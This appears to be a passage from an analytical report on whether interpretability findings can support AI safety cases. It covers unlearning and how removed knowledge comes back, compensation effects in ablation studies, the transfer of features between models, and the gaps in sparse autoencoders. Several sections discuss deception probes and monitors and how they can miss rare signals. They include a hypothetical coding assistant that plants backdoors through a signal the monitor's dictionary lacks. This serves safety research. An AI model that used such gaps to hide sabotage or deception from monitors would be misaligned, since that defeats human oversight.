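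The algorithm has to put every neuron into exactly one group, and it favours groups of similar size, so it would divide any network into non-overlapping modules, even a network whose neurons all had mixed selectivity. Yu and colleagues describe assigning each neuron to one group as a simplification that captures the neuron's main function. They compared their algorithm with other ways of grouping neurons but did not report the effect of removing a group. A safety case could therefore use their modules to decide where to look for a function, but not to claim that the function has been removed.

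Models probably differ in how separable their functions are. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares the effects of unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model, across models using the same data and algorithms. With all three algorithms, models with less entangled representations lost the target knowledge with less damage to what they were supposed to keep. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model will do as little damage to another. None of these studies removed a harmful tendency or isolated a part that plans, so safety arguments that depend on doing either have even less support than those that depend on removing knowledge.

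### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the intuitive assumption that changing what a model knows should start with finding where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", until the model lost the answer. Then they restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Layers that restored much of it presumably stored the fact.

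They then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%, so knowing where a fact seemed to be stored was almost no help in predicting how well an edit would work. For other editing goals, including erasing a fact, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The main editing method scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

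Their explanation is that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a changed answer is poor evidence that the old fact is gone. The experiment covered only short factual sentences and fairly small models. However, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Hwiyeong Lee and others that came to a similar conclusion about unlearning.

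These results left open whether the location of knowledge doesn't matter or whether the methods for finding it identify the wrong place. Researchers could not tell, because nobody knew where an ordinary model stores its knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues solved this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group. They then tried to remove the details of people in three of the groups, using three leading unlearning methods.

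Boglioni and colleagues scored each method on how well its changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though it did well on the usual tests of forgetting. A much simpler method scored 0.915 when the researchers specified which weights it should change, and it removed the addresses slightly better than SimNPO did. So the choice of weights can matter a great deal, and current methods don't find the right ones. The finding may not carry over fully to ordinary models, whose training does nothing to confine a fact to a small set of weights. The researchers acknowledge that these models may not store memories so locally.

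### How compensation distorts a removal test

Another problem with removal tests is that the rest of the network can respond to the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the last step converts the total into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a layer adds directly to the score of the model's answer. They can also replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measure how far the score falls. One would expect the score to fall by at least as much as the layer had added.

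Across 1,209 factual prompts, removing an attention layer (one that moves information between tokens) usually lowered the leading answer's score by less than that layer had contributed. A later attention layer often added more to the score than before, and some late layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

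A small example shows how this assumption misleads. Suppose part A adds 10 points to the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. Another part always subtracts 70% of whatever A adds, and a separate route through the network, B, adds 3 points.

| What the team does to A | A | Counterweight | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10 | −7 | +3 | 6 |
| Removes its signal | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
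| Swaps in its signal for the opposite answer | −10 | +7 | +3 | 0 |

When the team removes A's signal, the total falls by 3, so A looks no more important than B even though it contributes more than three times as much. The team might then stop examining A. If the team instead swaps in A's signal from a prompt with the opposite answer, the total falls to zero and the model favours neither answer. The team might conclude that the whole ability was in A, although B still works and would favour the right answer if A contributed nothing.

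Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found counterweights of this sort in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons along a scale *λ*, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They found that the contribution *E* of a later part followed a straight line:

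*E(λ) = c + γλ*

Of the 81 later parts that Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which means that the part opposes the signal. Because the line includes the undamaged model at *λ* = 1, these parts oppose the signal even before any damage, and removing the signal only ends that opposition. The researchers argue that this explains what looks like self-repair.

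They also show that the usual ways of removing a part, such as setting its output to zero or to its average, correspond to different values of *λ* for different prompts, so researchers who use them don't control how much signal they take away. When Han and colleagues gave neurons their activations from the other version of a problem, they in effect used *λ* = −1, which can exaggerate a part's importance. They got similar results with zeros and averages, so this choice probably doesn't account for their main finding.

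Counterweights may be only part of the explanation, because Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, with a one-word answer. Networks also seem to have true backups, parts that contribute little until others fail. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (units within the attention layers), and eight of them are known backups for one grammatical task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads by how much damage removing each one does. When researchers remove one head at a time, a backup ranks above an ordinary head only 60% of the time, which is close to chance. After they remove the three main heads for the task, the figure rises to 94%. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both responses in Pythia-410M, another small model. As researchers removed ten heads one after another, the backup response grew and the suppression of the answer almost disappeared.

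A team relying on removal should therefore remove suspected backups together with the main part and reduce the signal in steps. Compensation affects the other arguments too. If a model can still plan after researchers remove the part they believe does the planning, it may always have done some planning elsewhere, or a backup may have become important only because of the removal. Inspecting only that part would miss plans in the first case but not in the second. Researchers can try to tell the cases apart by measuring what the other parts contribute while the network is intact.

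### When a removed ability comes back

Suppose a developer removes the part of a model that seems to hold a dangerous skill in chemistry. Before the removal, the model completed 80 of 100 test tasks, and afterward it completes none. Testers then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) for an hour on ordinary instructions unrelated to chemistry, and it completes 65.

The removal may have left the knowledge in the weights and blocked only its route to the output, in which case the fine-tuning opened another route. Or a second part of the network may have held a copy. The model may also have learned the skill anew, although that is unlikely if the training data contained no chemistry. To check, the testers can give the same hour of fine-tuning to a comparable model that never had the skill. If that model completes only 5 tasks, most of the 65 must come from something that survived the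 removal.

Some removal methods may leave knowledge in the model that further training could recover. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes RMU, which trains an early layer so that its activations on hazardous text are close to a fixed random vector. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about the text. But the method doesn't require those layers to lose what they had learned, and further training might restore their input.

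Boglioni and colleagues tested for such a return in the models with invented people. After each method had removed its targets, they fine-tuned the model on the details of other people, so the training data did not contain the answers. They then asked for each of 100 removed email addresses 200 times and counted an address as leaked if it appeared at least once. Among the three leading methods, models leaked a large share of the addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and some after SimNPO. They leaked the fewest, but still some, after the simple method that was given the right weights to change. Guessing from people's names might explain some of the leaks, but it wouldn't explain why the results differed so much between methods.

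Precision did not always predict lasting removal. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO held up as well as the method that was given the right weights to change, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex was applied. Boglioni and colleagues also cite several papers from 2025 and 2026 in which knowledge came back after apparent removal. Given these results, it is reasonable to presume that supposedly removed knowledge is still there until a fine-tuning test suggests otherwise.

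The safety case for the chemistry model can include the claim that the current weights fail at tasks like those in the test, but not the claim that the model lacks the knowledge. With no successes in 100 independent tasks, the true success rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence. If the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, the relevant result is 65 tasks solved rather than zero, and the argument from removal fails.

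Keeping the weights private is not enough either, because developers fine-tune their own models. The leaks in the email experiment followed ordinary instruction training on data about unrelated people, much like a routine update. The claim should therefore expire whenever the weights change, like the claim about the deception probe.

If the skill had not come back after an hour, the developer could claim more in the safety case, but only for that amount and type of fine-tuning. Someone with the weights could train the model for a week, or on chemistry textbooks. If the comparison model had also reached 65 tasks, the removal might have been complete, but the developer still couldn't safely publish the weights, since anyone could put the skill back in an hour.

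## The assumption that findings carry over between networks

Developers retrain their models often, and re-establishing a safety claim every time the weights change takes a lot of work. They would rather study one network thoroughly and apply what they learn to the next. That works only if universality holds, meaning that the same features or algorithms recur in separately trained networks. Some safety arguments require this assumption. For example, developers can measure how well a deception detector works only on models that deceive, so they have to assume that the results carry over to the model they plan to deploy, which they hope is not deceptive.

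### What might recur, and where

Two networks can solve a problem by the same method but differ in details that an engineer would want to reuse. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the rotations of a square, where a quarter turn followed by a half turn makes a three-quarter turn. The networks consistently learned one algorithm, which represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Most groups have several such matrix representations, and the circuits a given network built from them, and the order in which it built them, were arbitrary. A researcher who knows the algorithm knows what to look for in a new network of this kind, but still has to examine the network to find out which circuits it learned.

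Engineers who want to reuse a probe on another network need individual features to recur there. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, which set their starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons were consistently active on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation, and some had an identifiable function, such as making the model more or less certain about the next token. The low percentage probably understates how much the networks share, because two networks may spread the same feature over many neurons in different ways.

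A third possibility is that the overall geometry recurs, so that items close together in one network are also close together in another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in the two kinds of model become more similar.

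What has to recur depends on how the safety case uses the finding.

| Networks compared | Safety step that relies on recurrence | What has to recur |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, different random seeds | Citing an analysis of one training run for a retrained model | The algorithm, including every route to the behaviour |
| Different architectures | Citing another company's findings about its own model | At least the algorithm |
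| Small and large models | Building a probe on a cheap model and using it on an expensive one | The feature, with a reliable way to translate between the models |
| Earlier and later versions of one model | Keeping a monitor after fine-tuning | The feature's direction and its usual strength |
| Models provoked into misbehaving and models that misbehave spontaneously | Testing a detector on model organisms and trusting it on the deployed model | The particular feature that the detector reads |

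In these steps, similar overall geometry is useful only as indirect evidence that the algorithm or the feature recurs.

### The Platonic hypothesis and its critics

Part of the evidence for similar geometry turned out to be an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons, width and depth, why common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks, even if the networks have nothing in common. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the full set of pairwise similarities between items in two networks. For unrelated networks, its value grows roughly in proportion to *d/n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of items, so wide networks look more alike than narrow ones. Depth matters because researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best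 match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs that could match by chance, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that each image was paired with the wrong caption, and recomputed the score many times. They took the value *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score *s* to

*(s − τ)/(1 − τ)*

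or to zero if *s* is below *τ*. A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.25 if *τ* is 0.20, but only 0.08 if *τ* is 0.35. When the score is the best match over all layers, they repeat the search for every shuffle, so the shuffled scores get the same number of lucky chances.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a different measure, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Among *n* items, unrelated networks of any width would share about *k/(n − 1)* of their *k* nearest neighbours, which here is 10/1,023, or 1%. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they name this weaker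 claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

The correction weakens the original hypothesis less than the fall in CKA suggests, because Huh and colleagues had reported only a very weak trend with CKA and a strong one with neighbours. But the remaining evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a correlation of 0.85 means that more capable models tend to agree more, not that they agree on 85% of neighbours.

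A linear probe could also fail when moved to a network that has all the same neighbours, because the probe makes a straight cut. Two maps of a country can show the same towns as closest to each other even if one map is badly stretched. A straight line that divides coastal towns from inland ones on the first map may have to bend on the second.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why an item can have the same neighbours in different networks even when the distances differ. In their model, an activation is a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the item, plus some noise. An item has the same attributes whichever network processes it, but the directions and their strengths depend on the network's architecture and training. Items that share many attributes are therefore close together in any good network,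 while the exact distances vary with the strengths.

To test this, they took 30 representations from 24 models with up to 4 billion parameters and trained a sparse autoencoder on each. Neighbours usually matched better across representations when computed from the sparse features than from the original activations, especially between images and text. The features of different models also matched one another thousands of standard deviations better than chance, which rules out coincidence but doesn't show how many of the features match. If their model is right, a finding such as "networks of this kind have a feature for insecure code" should carry over fairly well. A finished probe may not carry over, because its weights depend on the feature's direction and its threshold depends on the feature's strength.

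*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further objection from the philosophy of science, that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. Two networks may agree because both respond to something that usually accompanies a concept. For example, if two deception probes both detect made-up content instead of deception, their agreement would make researchers more confident in the wrong feature.

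According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), what two models share depends on the criterion for comparing them, and their training determines which criteria they reliably meet. A safety case should therefore name the criterion its argument relies on. Without one, the claim that "the two networks have similar representations" is as hard to check as the claim that "deception is linearly represented".

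### Moving a feature to another model

A more direct test is to take a feature from one network and see whether it still works in another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with pairs of models from the same family: Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they trained two linear maps, one in each direction, to reproduce the other model's activations and to undo each other. They trained the maps on ordinary internet text without feature labels, as the universality claim defined earlier requires.

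On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied without retraining to translated activations from the larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. This is good evidence that a probe for a larger model can be built on a smaller one, at least for ordinary features and closely related models.

Steering vectors gave a more mixed result. Chen and colleagues used them to make the Gemma models reply in other European languages. The transferred vectors worked on average, but their effectiveness varied by language. Some did nearly as well as vectors made for the receiving model, while others hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to do better. Transfer was weaker for vectors meant to make a model follow general formatting instructions.

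The same split appeared among sparse autoencoder features in the GPT-2 pair. Features related to sentence structure, such as one active on the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features related to meaning, such as one for food, tended to transfer either very well or badly. Deception presumably depends on meaning, so a developer should not expect a deception feature to transfer like the average feature.

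A feature can also gain a new function when researchers move it to another network. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head, and it still did so after they moved it to GPT-2 medium. But in the larger model it also activated attention, and they could not explain why. A developer who moves a steering vector between models therefore needs to check for new side effects as well as the intended effect.

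The maps were far from perfect. In one test, the smaller model did the first part of the computation and the larger model finished it from the translated activations. The GPT-2 combination predicted text about as well as the small model alone, but the combination for Gemma, the largest pair, did clearly worse than either model. Chen and colleagues did not test pairs from different families, so their results are not evidence that a probe would carry over from one company's model to another's.

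Two models may not have matching lists of features even when researchers can accurately convert one model's activations into the other's. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) calls this conversion translation and distinguishes it from concept consistency, in which individual concepts match one to one. The two are equivalent in theory under certain conditions, but in the paper's experiments, training for one did not reliably produce the other. A developer who moves a single probe between models relies on translation, while one who labels the dangerous entries in one model's dictionary and reuses the labels for another model relies on concept consistency and needs separate evidence for it.

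The evidence that findings carry over between successive stages of one model's training is moderately encouraging. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of the neurons with counterparts in the other models still had them at later stages. But a neuron could keep its counterpart while its function changes in both models, so this doesn't show that a monitor would keep working. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs and found strikingly similar large-scale structure, although one part, associated with spacing in the text, went through a stage in two of the runs that was absent in the other two. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 report that sparse autoencoders usually transfer between a base model and its chat version. This gives developers a reason to try the old monitor first after an update, but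 they still have to test it.

### Sparse autoencoders that disagree about one network

Some of the best-known evidence against universality comes from disagreement between autoencoders trained on the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. With dictionaries of 131,000 directions for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models. Since each comparison involved only one network, the disagreement came from the autoencoders, not from differences between networks.

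The tool's settings can greatly change the result. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a single layer of Pythia-70M and varied *k*, the number of directions the autoencoder can use for each token. They trained three autoencoders for each value of *k* and called a feature stable if it had a close match in each of the other two autoencoders.

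| *k* | Stable features |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

At the highest setting, 69% of the features were never active, and even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. The network was the same throughout, so these percentages don't measure how much two networks have in common.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of the features in a given autoencoder reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share to about 8% but no further. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

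The individual directions of the unstable features changed from one autoencoder to the next, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 nearly every time, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the random seed affects which set an autoencoder learns.

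Curved representations cause a similar ambiguity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) compared different types of autoencoder trained on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders' individual directions matched poorly, and so did their activations on random text. But on inputs from a single curve, such as the days of the week, the autoencoders gave closely matching positions for each input along the curve. One autoencoder might have a direction for each day while another has several overlapping ones, yet both preserve the order of the days. A monitor that reads all the features representing a curve may therefore be more reliable than one that reads a single feature.

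To find out whether two networks differ, researchers need to know how much autoencoders trained on the same network differ. Suppose that two autoencoders trained on network A share 60% of their features, and so do two trained on network B. If an autoencoder from A and one from B share 55% after translation, most of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. If they share only 20%, the networks differ or the translation is poor. If autoencoders trained on the same network share only 3%, as at Lim and colleagues' highest setting, the comparison reveals little about either network.

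Measuring stability is still useful because it can reveal findings that have nothing to do with what a network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Heap and colleagues' experiments showed that automated explanations could still score well on networks with random weights. A stable feature is therefore more likely to reflect something real about the network, but its stability doesn't show that a different network has the same feature.

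Researchers don't yet agree on what makes a feature stable. Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable, although they had expected the opposite because a crowded region offers more ways to choose directions. Crowding was the best single predictor of stability, with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. How often a feature was active scored 0.61. The matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the next-closest features were not. This is evidence against the possible explanation that almost any direction in a crowded region will have a match by accident. Lim and colleagues did not test whether matched features also have the same effect on the model's output.

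Their work also shows that a classifier can fail when moved between model families. They trained one on Pythia-70M to predict stability from six measurements. It worked almost as well on the larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, because one of the measurements varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. Rescaling the measurements to GPT-2's range, which required no labels, raised the score to 0.77. A deception probe could fail in the same way if a developer moved it to a new model without adjusting its scale and threshold.

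### Why a high average doesn't cover a rare feature

Suppose a developer wants to use a deception probe for an old model on a new one. The developer compares the two models on 10,000 texts, finds an average similarity of 0.944 on a scale from 0 to 1, and concludes that the probe will transfer. The invented figures below show what the average could hide.

| Type of text | Number of texts | Similarity |
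|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 9,000 | 0.95 |
| Computer code | 990 | 0.90 |
| An AI hiding sabotage | 10 | 0.10 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.944 |

The models barely agree on the only texts that matter for the probe. If they had agreed on these texts as well as they do on ordinary prose, the average would have been 0.945, which is only 0.001 higher and too small a difference for anyone to detect the failure.

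If the similarity is zero for a fraction *p* of the texts, the average can still be as high as *1 − p*. The average can therefore be 0.99 even if the similarity is zero for every text of a type that makes up less than 1% of the sample. A small sample may also contain no texts of a rare type. If one text in 10,000 involves hidden sabotage, a random sample of 1,024 texts, the number of image–caption pairs that Gröger and colleagues used, has about a 90% chance of containing none.

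The same problem affects the maps that translate activations. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and contributes a tenth of the activation's variance on those tokens. It accounts for only 0.001% of the variance overall. A map that reproduces 99% of the variance could lose a thousand such features completely, and training the map to reduce its average error does little to prevent this.

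These calculations show only that a rare feature could fail to transfer, but there is some evidence that rare concepts do transfer less well. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, in groups of 500 ordered by frequency. Agreement about which words were neighbours fell steadily as the words became rarer. The shortfall from maximum agreement grew roughly as *1/√f*, where *f* is a word's frequency. By this rule, if the shortfall is 0.02 for a common word, it would be 0.2 for a word 100 times rarer. The trend persisted when they used only single-token words, and when they used only nouns, verbs or adjectives. Bangachev and colleagues attribute the trend to noise, because a model has fewer examples from which to learn a rare word.

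Nobody knows whether this rule extends to a concept like sabotage, which is far rarer than any of these words. The same paper's results on sparse features don't answer the question, because the researchers discarded features active on fewer than one item in 100,000 as probable noise. Frequency alone also doesn't explain stability, since the two were only weakly linked in Lim and colleagues' autoencoders.

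Studies that measure a feature's importance by its average effect can also miss features that matter only in rare cases. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features hardly changed how well GPT-2 predicted ordinary text. Many of these features responded to word fragments or punctuation, so most of them probably don't matter much. But removing a feature that mattered only during sabotage would hardly change the average either.

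A developer can test more directly whether rare features transfer. It could choose 60 harmless features that are about as rare as the dangerous one and build a probe for each on the old model. It would then fit the map on text that contains none of these features, translate the new model's activations, and count how many probes still work. If all 60 do, the share of such features that fail to transfer is probably below 5%. The result applies to the deception probe only if deception resembles the harmless features in the ways that affect transfer, but that is a much weaker assumption than the one behind the average.

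### From model organisms to the deployed model

For a detector tested on model organisms to work on the deployed model, the feature it relies on must keep its direction and strength, and spontaneous deception must involve that feature. Developers can make the first condition more likely to hold by training the organisms from the same base model as the product, and they can check it with harmless features. The second condition is about behaviour, and studies of seeds, model sizes and architectures provide almost no evidence on it. Two networks could have identical features, yet one could deceive people without activating the feature that deception activates in the other.

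The closest evidence comes from Cooney and colleagues, whose lie detectors did worse on lies learned in training than on instructed ones, although researchers had provoked both kinds. Spontaneous deception could differ even more from instructed lies, which is Goldowsky-Dill's main doubt about features learned from artificial examples. It could also differ less, if both draw on the same general concept of deception that a model learns from human writing.

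A developer can hold out an entire method of producing deception, since more organisms of the same kind would not resolve this. For instance, the developer can build the probe on instructed lies and lies learned by imitation, then test it on lies that emerge when reinforcement learning rewards them, which is closer to how deception might arise by accident. Real incidents would be an even better test. When a monitor of a model's actions detects the model misreporting its work, the developer can save the activations and check whether the probe would have raised an alarm. These cases would be biased towards deception clumsy enough for another monitor to detect, but nobody would have designed them with the probe in mind.

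## The assumption that an explanation is complete and unique

A developer can avoid the problem of transfer by studying the model it plans to deploy. Suppose its researchers examine the coding assistant's activations for months and report that they found no mechanism for sabotage. A safety case that concludes there is none needs two more premises. The first is coverage, which means that the method would have found any mechanism that matters. The second is uniqueness, which means that the researchers' explanation describes how the network works and no rival explanation fits the same evidence.

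If the explanation is incomplete, the researchers may never have described the part of the activations that contains the sabotage. If it is not unique, they may have described the right part but misinterpreted it. For example, they might conclude that the assistant reports failed checks because it has read the log, when it reports them because it has detected that a person will read the log too. Both explanations fit every test in which a person reads the log.

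### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

For a sparse autoencoder, researchers can put a number on part of the coverage problem. The autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, and researchers usually report the share of variance it explains:

*1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)*

A search through the dictionary covers only the reconstructed part. Anything in the reconstruction error has no entry, so nobody can label or monitor it.

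Leo Gao and others found in 2024 that the error falls as the dictionary grows, but towards a floor above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error using 329 autoencoders for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation and tested it on new activations. It predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

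The predictable part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, so Engels and colleagues suspect that it contains features the dictionary has yet to learn. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of directions active at once did not change. In the other layers they checked, it seemed to shrink a little. If the trend in the middle layers continues, no dictionary of this kind will capture the nonlinear error there. A better procedure for choosing which directions to use cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

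The model uses the nonlinear error. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction and let the model continue, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. It is less clear what the nonlinear part consists of. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and automated explanations of its directions were about five percentage points less accurate. These small gaps are weak evidence that the nonlinear part has a different structure. But whatever its structure, a safety case has a problem if the model uses something that the researchers can't interpret.

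Variance may also overstate how much an autoencoder captures. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. This estimate is rough because converting prediction errors into computing power is difficult. Bushnaq added that an autoencoder could miss half or even nine-tenths of a model's features and still raise the model's prediction error only slightly.

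### A decisive signal in the missing 5%

Suppose, for example, that the activations at some layer have a variance of 100 and an autoencoder explains 95 of it. The coding assistant plants a backdoor whenever it detects a certain rare situation, which occurs on one token in 10,000. It marks the situation by adding a vector of length 2 to the activation, in a direction that the autoencoder's dictionary lacks.

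A later layer multiplies the signal by 5, which adds 10 to the score of the backdoored code relative to the safe code. The signal therefore moves the backdoored code from 5 points behind to 5 points ahead. A language model turns a lead of *s* points into odds of *eˢ* to 1, so if these are the only two options, the probability of a backdoor rises from 0.7% to 99.3%.

The signal's squared length is 4. By missing it, the autoencoder loses 4% of the variance on tokens where the signal is present and 0.0004% overall. The unexplained 5% could contain 12,500 such signals.

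Rarity is only part of the problem. Even if the researchers had collected exactly the tokens on which the assistant prepares a backdoor, the autoencoder could have explained 96% of the variance on those tokens and still missed the signal for the backdoor. A signal that is small compared with the rest of the activation can still determine the output if later layers respond to it strongly.

The average prediction error would not reveal the gap either. If the researchers replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the loss would rise by about 5 on an affected token but by only 0.0005 on average. They could find the signal by comparing the assistant's output with and without the replacement, because the replacement would remove the backdoor. A developer should therefore report the inputs on which the replacement changes behaviour most, as well as the average rise in loss,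 though this works only if the test inputs include the rare situation.

### Many explanations for one small network

Even a method that leaves nothing out can produce more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a network small enough for every possible circuit to be checked. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". A mechanistic explanation has to specify which way the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

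The researchers deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 smaller networks, or circuits, that still gave all the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways. Most of these explanations contradict one another about either the algorithm or its location.

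XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, and many mechanisms can produce the same outputs for four inputs. Training a network on more tasks restricts which mechanisms will work. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

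Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so we don't know whether the effect of its varied training data outweighs the effect of its size. Even in the small networks, choosing the simplest explanation did not identify a unique one. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects multiple explanations to stop being a problem in large models needs to show why.

The problem hardly matters for predicting the network's answers on the inputs tested, since any of the 85 circuits does that. But a researcher who wants to rule out a dangerous mechanism has to show that every explanation that fits is harmless, not just one.

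### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers who look for a particular algorithm in a network need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. For example, the sentence "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to" should continue with "Ana". A simple algorithm would record whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers fit an invertible map *φ* that translates activations into new coordinates, one block of which should hold the record. They replace that block for the Ana and Ben sentence with the same block from a sentence whose giver was named first, translate the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change from "Ana" to "Ben". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such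 swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
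- At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network already solves the task.

Large language models seem to come close to meeting these conditions in practice. If no layer loses information, an activation identifies the whole input. A flexible enough map can then compute the algorithm's answer after a swap and choose an activation that makes the network output that answer, so the map, rather than the network, performs the algorithm.

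The experiments went further than the theorem, because the matching also worked on networks that couldn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to match the algorithm for sentences like the one about Ana and Ben to language models with random weights, with 100% accuracy. They also matched it, less accurately, to trained models that were too small to have learned the task.

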